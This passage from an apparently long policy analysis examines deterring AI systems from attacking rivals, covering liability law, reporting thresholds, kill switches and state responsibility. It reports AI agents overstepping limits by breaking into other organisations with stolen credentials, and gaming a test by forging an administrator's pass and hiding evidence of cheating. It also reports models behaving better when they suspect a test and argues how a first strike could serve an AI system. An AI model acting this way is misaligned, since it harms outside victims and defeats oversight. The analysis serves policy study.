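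Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a player could promise restraint and still attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

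Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. When both players' threats were highly credible, conflict accelerated. No model ever chose to accommodate or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines changed how the models played. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. A system that believed it had one last chance to stop a growing rival would be under similar pressure.

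These results apply more to threats between rivals than to threats from an enforcer. A rival's threat raises the expected punishment for attacking, but it can also make the rival look more likely to attack first. In the earlier example, if a threat raises r from 0.3 to 0.5, the loss that a strike avoids grows from 27 to 45. The threat then encourages an attack unless it also raises the expected punishment above 45. An outside enforcer that punishes only attackers avoids this problem, because a system that holds back has no reason to fear it.

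Payne's games had no such enforcer. They also gave the models little reason to back down, because every game between different models ended with a winner, and a model playing a national leader itself loses nothing when its imaginary country suffers a nuclear attack. The three models are also well behind those available at the end of 2026. The study is good evidence that language models do not automatically give in to threats, but weaker evidence of how an AI system would respond to a threat against itself.

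### Fear of punishment and trained values

An AI system may refrain from attacking because it expects a penalty, or because training has made it avoid certain acts whether or not anyone would punish them. The two cases can look the same from outside until the chance of getting caught changes. As attacks become harder to attribute, a system restrained only by expected punishment becomes more dangerous, while a system with reliable values does not.

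Some of the restraint in the 2026 incidents seems to come from trained values. In one of AISI's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 described the attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". During the July intrusion, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for permission on the message board. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. A third agent chose on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. None of these systems cited a penalty as a reason for holding back.

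These examples also show how uneven such values can be. Agents that were breaking into a company objected to sending one polite email. In AISI's replays, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. They could make the right judgment, but it did not govern their actions during a long task. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. In the other attacking runs, any values the model had may have played no part.

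Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, possibly because their training gave them better values. But they also recognized far more often that the scenario was a test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behave well because they think someone is watching, their restraint resembles deterrence and could disappear when they believe they are unobserved. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed its targets were real, since it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

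An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by placing a model in the same situation several times, varying only how likely the model thinks it is to be caught and what penalty it expects. The model would have to find the scenario convincing, which is becoming harder to achieve as models get better at recognizing tests.

Trained values can also strengthen deterrence by making rivals less afraid of each other, so that less reliable attribution is enough to prevent a first strike. This works only if each system has evidence of the other's restraint. A record of no attacks in testing would reassure a rival only to the extent that it believed the model behaves the same way outside tests.

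## Who is legally answerable when an AI system attacks on its own?

Because courts cannot fine or imprison an AI model, legal penalties fall on the people and companies behind it, such as the developer that trained the model or the business that deployed it. Existing US law was a poor fit for the intrusions of 2026. The main computer-crime statute requires intent, the best-known victim chose not to sue, and most of the incidents were too small for state reporting laws to cover.

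### How a penalty on a company can restrain its model

Legal liability can affect even a model that knows nothing about the law, because it gives the developer a reason to pay for containment. Suppose the victim of an attack by a developer's model has a 40% chance of winning $100 million in damages from the developer. Each attack then has an expected cost to the developer of $40 million. If better containment cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 2%, it saves the developer an average of $3.2 million a year, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that much for it. If the victim has only a 5% chance of winning, the same containment is worth $400,000 a year.

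Penalizing the company avoids some of the problems with threatening the model itself, because the company still exists when the penalty arrives and its managers care about money. But the penalty works only by getting the company to take precautions beforehand, so it does not restrain an agent that has already escaped.

It may also be unclear which company should pay. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the firm's live database. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, and PocketOS used the agent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), refuses to treat AI agents as independent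 actors. His position rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among the companies.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the only obvious defendant because it had trained the models and run the test. It had also admitted responsibility.

### Criminal law requires intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Some of its offenses cover reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Congressman Ted Lieu has pointed out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. However, OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into a test program, and nothing published suggests that anyone intended them to break into Hugging Face.

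Some of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. No court has yet decided whether to treat such reasoning as the developer's own intent. Soon after the intrusion, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised the question of company liability under the CFAA. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and that "no one could be liable under current law".

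Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the FBI had not announced an investigation by late September. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, responded by telling Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

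Under Patel's approach, a developer that lawfully builds a general-purpose model and then loses control of it faces little risk of prosecution. The approach also helps a developer that secretly welcomes an attack on a competitor, because the developer can call the attack an accident and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations, so a developer will find it harder to claim that the next attack was unforeseeable.

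Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want criminal law to follow similar reasoning. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Chinese-language account, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

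OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, including the June 27 advice that there was no need to stop the test.

### Negligence, product liability and the choice to sue

Civil claims are easier to win because the victim only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. In a negligence claim, it must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Weil thinks it is plausible to argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored its agents more closely, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting.

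Other civil claims look weaker. Victims of hacking can sue under the CFAA, but they have to show a violation of it, which again means proving intent. Hawley argues that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay if they design them recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But product liability generally applies to products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of the attack. US courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may be most of what a rival company suffers.

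Some proposals would remove the need to prove carelessness. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing tort law and the FTC's powers could support civil cases, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful the developer was. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act takes this approach. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

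Strict liability can lead a developer to cancel a test that it would run under a negligence rule. Suppose a test is worth $8 million to the developer but has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm to others. A stronger sandbox would cost $5 million and halve that chance, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Running the test without the sandbox would probably be negligent, so under a negligence rule the developer buys it and runs the test, and the victims bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for that harm too, so it would cancel the test.

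Strict liability also spares the victim from proving what precautions the developer took, when most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. But it may stop useful work, including safety tests, because the developer pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit.

Several proposals limit strict liability to the most dangerous cases. In a statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, recommended it for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to the most advanced general-purpose systems. For less capable ones, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had been careful.

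All of these claims require someone to bring them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in late July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). He later cited a lack of resources. The $100 million in computing resources he requested might compensate Hugging Face if OpenAI agreed, but would set no legal precedent for other developers.

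Smaller victims often have little financial reason to sue. In the US each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a company that spends $3 million on a lawsuit to recover a $2 million loss ends up worse off even if it wins. A developer can therefore cause many small harms without paying for any of them.

This weakens the Trump administration's case against new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's AI policy, argue that existing liability law is a better way to keep AI safe. Bessent also told lawmakers he opposed the "liability exemption" that he said AI companies were asking for. But refusing an exemption has little effect if victims don't sue. Even if they do sue after a very large attack, a company cannot pay more than it owns.

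### Why the intrusions fell below the reporting thresholds

Regulation does not depend on the victim. California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

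The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of incident count, and the July intrusion clearly met the definition of none of them:

| What California requires developers to report | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No sign of damage on this scale |
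| Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is debatable because the agents forged an administrator's pass and tried to hide evidence of cheating. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption might not apply. Even then, regulators would have to show that the behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

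The agents' actions on the German wiki fell even further short of the threshold. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose these incidents, and Arnold told the magazine that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use similar thresholds, and neither takes effect until the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit might find the weak containment that allowed the 2026 intrusions even if no single incident was large enough to report.

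A first strike on another AI company might not be reportable in California either. The law counts intangible property, so destroying model weights that cost more than $1 billion could qualify. It does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares. An attack that shut down a rival for a month and drove away its customers could therefore ruin the company without reaching the threshold, if nobody was hurt.

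Even where the law applies, the developer usually doesn't have to report until serious harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a decisive strike.

California can act on some earlier warning signs. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, can seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if no reportable incident has occurred.

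Congress could still override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding obligations on incident reporting and audits. In November Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a revised outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one.

### Investigations and the White House Accord

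Because the intrusions fell below these thresholds, officials who wanted information had to use other powers. Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states, as well as California, demanded information from OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection laws. These laws target companies that deceive their customers, so they poorly fit a company that lost control of its software and harmed an outsider.

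Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He also asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is liable when AI goes rogue (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Altman declined to attend the September 30 hearing, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

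The day Hawley's investigation became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). A group of House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release their incident logs. These inquiries can embarrass a company and produce evidence for new laws, but Congress cannot convict a developer or award damages to a victim.

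The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The accord calls for companies to adopt "layers of controls and audits", and President Trump called it "morally binding". On October 9, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. The group did not rely on any new legal power to punish them.

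The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Auditors could help with attribution as well as prevention if they can inspect a company's logs without asking permission each time. METR and Redwood Research could not do this when they reviewed the July intrusion. OpenAI restricted their access and had the final say over what they published. The accord is voluntary, but it may be easier to enforce than that suggests. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it might accuse a company of deception for publicly promising an audit and not holding one.

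### European rules

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the European Union's rules, written for human operators and static software, only partly cover autonomous agents. Europe also depends on American models whose terms of use the US government can change.

The EU has some powers that US states lack. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers mainly concern models on that market, so it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a US company is still testing in the US.

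A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove fault. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so an AI company could not use it if a rival's agents destroyed its systems.

### Government orders to shut down a model

Governments can act against a model much faster than a court can decide a case. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in practice this disabled the models for every customer. The government did not have to prove that either model had attacked anyone. The order was probably brief or allowed exceptions, since the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July.

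The directive is weaker evidence that a government could stop an attack like the one in July. OpenAI's agents were running inside the company, so cutting off customers would not have affected them. Officials would also have needed to know about the attack, and OpenAI itself did not know until a week after it ended.

Governments don't always push for restraint, either. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance.

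Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also create an emergency power under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

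The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident it covers. The maximum daily penalty would be $2 million for ordinary violations and $20 million for ignoring an emergency order. At the higher rate, a developer that expected to gain $1 billion by keeping a model running could defy an order for 50 days before the penalties canceled the gain.

The bill would probably not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI intrusion began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Depending on how regulators define a system, a new model could be exempt during its first year on sale.

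At the end of November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended. Other lawmakers have proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*) and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. These details matter for first strikes because an AI system could exploit the switch by staging an attack that appears to come from a rival, so that the government shuts the rival down. Requiring strong evidence before a shutdown would reduce this danger but give a real attacker more time.

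### Would liability make developers hide attacks?

Supporters of liability expect it to make developers contain their systems better. Hawley says that AI companies would take safety more seriously if they had to pay for the damage. The main objection is that larger damage awards also give developers more reason to hide attacks.

Current penalties for concealment are too small to offset this. In the earlier calculation, disclosure was the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeded K / (K + E), where K is the loss from publicity and E is the extra loss for hiding the incident. If K is $30 million and E is California's maximum penalty of $1 million, that chance must exceed 97%. Suppose instead that the penalty for concealment were $2 million a day, the ordinary maximum in the Kill Switch Act, and that outsiders discovered the incident 60 days after the reporting deadline. E would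 be $120 million, and disclosure would be better whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 20%.

Legislators can also make reporting incidents less damaging to developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries, so a developer can inform the state without informing its customers. But other companies and the public may not learn enough to protect themselves.

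Protecting employees who speak out raises the chance of discovery. California bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. An employee who revealed something like the wiki episode might not be protected, because it was not clearly a violation or a catastrophic risk.

Events in 2026 give some support to each side. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its past tests and disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations, even though this exposed it to lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack promptly, when the victim already knew about the break-in and was looking for the culprit, but it did not disclose the wiki episode until outsiders had found it. The same liability law applied in both of OpenAI's cases, so fear of damages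 alone cannot explain the difference, and the chance of discovery probably mattered more.

Nobody has yet tested how developers behave when the damages are large. Rossini (2026) wrote on December 2, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers. Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can handle many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that loss of control raises harder questions. If legislators close the liability gaps without raising the penalty for concealment, developers may contain their systems better but report fewer attacks. Legislators would then struggle to tell whether attacks had become rarer or only harder to see.

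## When would a state retaliate for an attack by an AI system?

If a developer and its victim are in different countries, both the victim and its government may respond. The government can do things that no court can order, such as imposing sanctions on another country or sabotaging its data centers.

Suppose an AI system run by Arden, a company in Country A, disables the AI system of Borel, a rival in Country B. Nobody is hurt, but Borel loses its models and most of its customers. Investigators in Country B trace the attack to Arden's computers, and Country B's government has to decide whether Country A is responsible and how to respond.

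### When the attack counts as the state's own

A state is not automatically responsible for what companies on its territory do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly follow them. An AI model has no status of its own under these rules, so Country B has to link the attack to Country A through people. It can do so in three main ways:

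1. A state organ carried out the attack. If Country A's army or intelligence service ran the system, the attack is Country A's act, even if the officers exceeded their orders.
2. Arden acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
3. Country A acknowledged the attack afterwards and adopted it as its own.

A state's control over an attacker is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the US had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that the US was not responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, because there was no proof that the US had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a large military contract with Arden would not make Country A responsible, but an official's order to disable Borel would.

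AI agents complicate this because they may exceed their instructions. Suppose Country A hires Arden to test the security of its own networks, and the system attacks Borel instead. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not normally assume the risk that others will carry them out unlawfully. But a state with effective control of the operation remains responsible even if those carrying it out ignore a particular instruction. A government that closely directs an AI operation therefore takes on more legal risk than one that leaves the details to a contractor.

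The best-known case of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The court found that the students who stormed it did not act for Iran at first, but became agents of the state when Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Approval alone is usually not enough, so Country A could praise Arden without becoming responsible for the attack. Ordering Arden to keep Borel's system offline would make it responsible.

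### Due diligence when the attack is private

Even if the attack was entirely private, Country A may be responsible for failing to stop it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Under this duty of due diligence, states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate another state's rights.

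If Country A learns that Arden's system is attacking Borel, the duty requires Country A to take reasonable steps to stop the attack, such as ordering Arden to shut the system down. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by international lawyers, applies the duty to cyber operations with serious consequences but does not require states to monitor every private network.

A government that has shown it can control its developers will find it harder to claim that it was powerless. The US showed such control with the export-control directive to Anthropic that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe. If Country A had previously given a company a similar order, Country B could reasonably ask why Arden's system was still running a day after Country A learned of the attack.

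Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. Germany and the Netherlands accept it as law, while Britain and Israel doubt that enough states have treated it that way. In 2015, a group of UN experts listed a similar commitment as a voluntary norm.

### Which responses are lawful

| Response | Example in this case | What Country B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, or another unfriendly but lawful act | Expelling diplomats, banning Arden's products | No breach by Country A |
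| Countermeasure | Disrupting a government network in Country A until it stops Arden | A breach by Country A, which may be its failure to stop the attack |
| Plea of necessity | Disabling the servers that Arden's system is using | Grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it |
| Force in self-defense | Bombing Arden's data center | An armed attack, and a response that is necessary and proportionate |

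Most economic sanctions belong in the first row, although some break trade treaties and then need a further justification.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as hacking another government, but that a state may lawfully use to make another state meet its obligations. It must be proportionate and avoid force. Country B normally has to ask Country A to comply first, and it must stop once Country A does. These rules limit deterrence, because if Country A has shut the system down and offered compensation, Country B can't lawfully hack Country A's networks to discourage the next attack. If Country B takes countermeasures and is wrong about Country A's role, Country B has broken the law.

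The threshold for responding with force is much higher. It requires an armed attack, which has to be comparable in scale and effects to a serious military attack. Disabling a company's computers without deaths or physical destruction would probably not qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether very large economic losses would, and about whether a private group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it.

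Many governments accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that may appear years later. The dark-forest argument for striking is that a weak rival may become strong, and few justifications for force are harder to defend in law.

### Why a state may not wait for proof

Country B can begin with unfriendly acts, which require no finding against Country A. Few such disputes reach an international court, and a government that relies on secret intelligence may refuse to publish its evidence.

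The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014 is a close precedent. Hackers destroyed much of the company's data and published its emails. Within a month the FBI blamed North Korea, although some security researchers found the published evidence unconvincing. In January 2015 the US imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and did not treat it as an act of war.

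A victim state may also pressure a government that it does not accuse of the attack. After criminals shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the criminals. He later warned President Putin that the US would act if Russia did not. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil, including a man US officials linked to the pipeline attack. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

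Military retaliation seems much less likely. In survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider (2019), reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Americans who read about attacks on the US were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. The surveys measured public opinion about attacks by people, so they are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it feared that an AI system was about to strike again.

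### How an accident could look like a state attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individuals, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia, a US ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but a Chinese ministry that found the same model in its systems might have concluded that the intrusion was deliberate.

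Political tension changes how a government should interpret the same evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given month that Country A orders an intrusion, and a 4% chance that one of its companies causes one by accident and leaves identical traces. If Country B finds those traces, it should be 20% confident that the intrusion was ordered. If a crisis raises the chance of an order to 10%, it should be 71% confident.

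If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to a Reuters report published in the Jerusalem Post as *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The report covers proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks.

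Jiang describes how automated defenses could make matters worse. In the hypothetical case, Borel's defensive AI might respond to the intrusion by disabling Arden's servers. Country A, unaware of the intrusion, would see an attack from Country B and might retaliate.

Rival states have hacked each other for decades with little serious escalation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* attributes this partly to human operators, who calibrated the attacks and could pause or abort them. Autonomous agents would work faster and fail in ways that are less well understood.

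A government's own AI can also mislead it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about a US Special Operations Command analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

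### Sabotage as deterrence

States might also act before any attack has happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build it alone, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has three steps:

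1. A state fears that a rival with superintelligence would dominate it, or would lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. It therefore sabotages the rival's project, beginning with cyberattacks and moving to physical attacks on data centers or power supplies if those fail.
3. Because the rival expects this, it does not race for superintelligence in the first place.

The proposal is partly a prediction, based on the view that states already have the means and motive for such sabotage, and partly a recommendation that governments make the standoff more stable.

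Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines the prediction for a case in which the US leads and China considers sabotage. He ranks China's options by severity. Cyberattacks come first, followed by covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data center's cables. Beyond those are assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and, finally, nuclear explosions. He then estimates how likely each premise is, assuming that the ones before it hold:

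| Premise | An argument for it | An argument against it | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the US has superintelligence | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into military dominance | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon | About 70% |
| China's sabotage delays US development by at least six months | China would not trust the US to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, and might expect to catch up anyway | About 60% |
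| The US backs down | Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China | The US might think China is bluffing, or continue in underground data centers | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

Delaney draws on criticism from people at the research organizations RAND and MIRI and at his own institute, and on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One dispute concerns red lines. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but a country can approach superintelligence by adding a little computing power at a time, so there may never be an obvious moment to intervene. The counterargument is that ambiguous threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if NATO countries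 never did so. Small acts of sabotage could also show where the limits are before anyone launches missiles.

Under MAIM, an AI system that attacks rivals could also face retaliation from powerful governments. If they saw the attack on Borel as the start of a bid for dominance, they might destroy Arden's data centers. That would incapacitate the system, and they would not need to prove who had ordered the attack.

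Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI system for becoming too capable, even if the system had not attacked anyone. If Arden's system expected Country B to sabotage it as soon as it became powerful enough, holding back would do little to protect it, and it would have more reason to strike first.

States would have a similar reason to strike first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has to attack before it is built. The rival might choose a limited attack with conventional weapons or hacking, because it expects to contain the war that follows. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* points out that a government could attack merely because it believes a rival is about to build such a system, whether or not one is possible.

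This is dark-forest reasoning applied to states, which fear a rival's sudden growth as Liu's civilizations fear a technological explosion. Katzke and Futerman think states can escape it. In their model, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, so reliable verification could keep the peace. Delaney agrees that a MAIM standoff could last only with verification.

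Some measures that would make MAIM more stable could also help an AI attacker. One measure Delaney lists is to leave AI projects without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rival states can watch and sabotage them without using missiles. He offers this to readers who prefer MAIM to a US race, but does not endorse it. If Borel did this, Arden's system could exploit the same weaknesses.

### When the state ordered or welcomed the attack

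If Country A ordered the attack, it rewards the attack instead of punishing it. It can pay Arden, shield its staff from prosecution and refuse to hand over its records. The system then faces almost no penalty unless someone abroad can act against it.

Other governments can still try to deter Country A. A government is in some ways easier to deter than an AI agent, because it remembers past penalties and has trade, money and alliances to lose. But AI also makes attacks more attractive to governments. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as their initial technical resources ran out. AI agents could ease that shortage. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 accepted a risk of exposure by running its campaign through an American company's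 model.

Country A could also deny giving the order and claim that Arden had lost control of a test. This excuse is plausible because several other companies did lose control of tests in 2026.

A state may welcome an attack it did not order. If Country A says nothing and Arden's system stops by itself, Country A has neither directed the attack nor adopted it. Country B can complain only that Country A breached its duty of due diligence, and it must show that Country A knew or should have known about the attack in time. Country A therefore has a reason to avoid finding out what its companies' systems are doing.

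Sponsoring an attack is risky for the sponsor too. Just Security warns that agents built to defeat an adversary's defenses would probably also be the best at resisting shutdown. A government that ordered an attack might be unable to call it off when the victim threatened to retaliate.

### Have sanctions and indictments deterred state hackers?

The US has tried to deter Chinese hacking since at least 2014, when it charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on hackers, and that summer officials let it be known that they were preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. That September he and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

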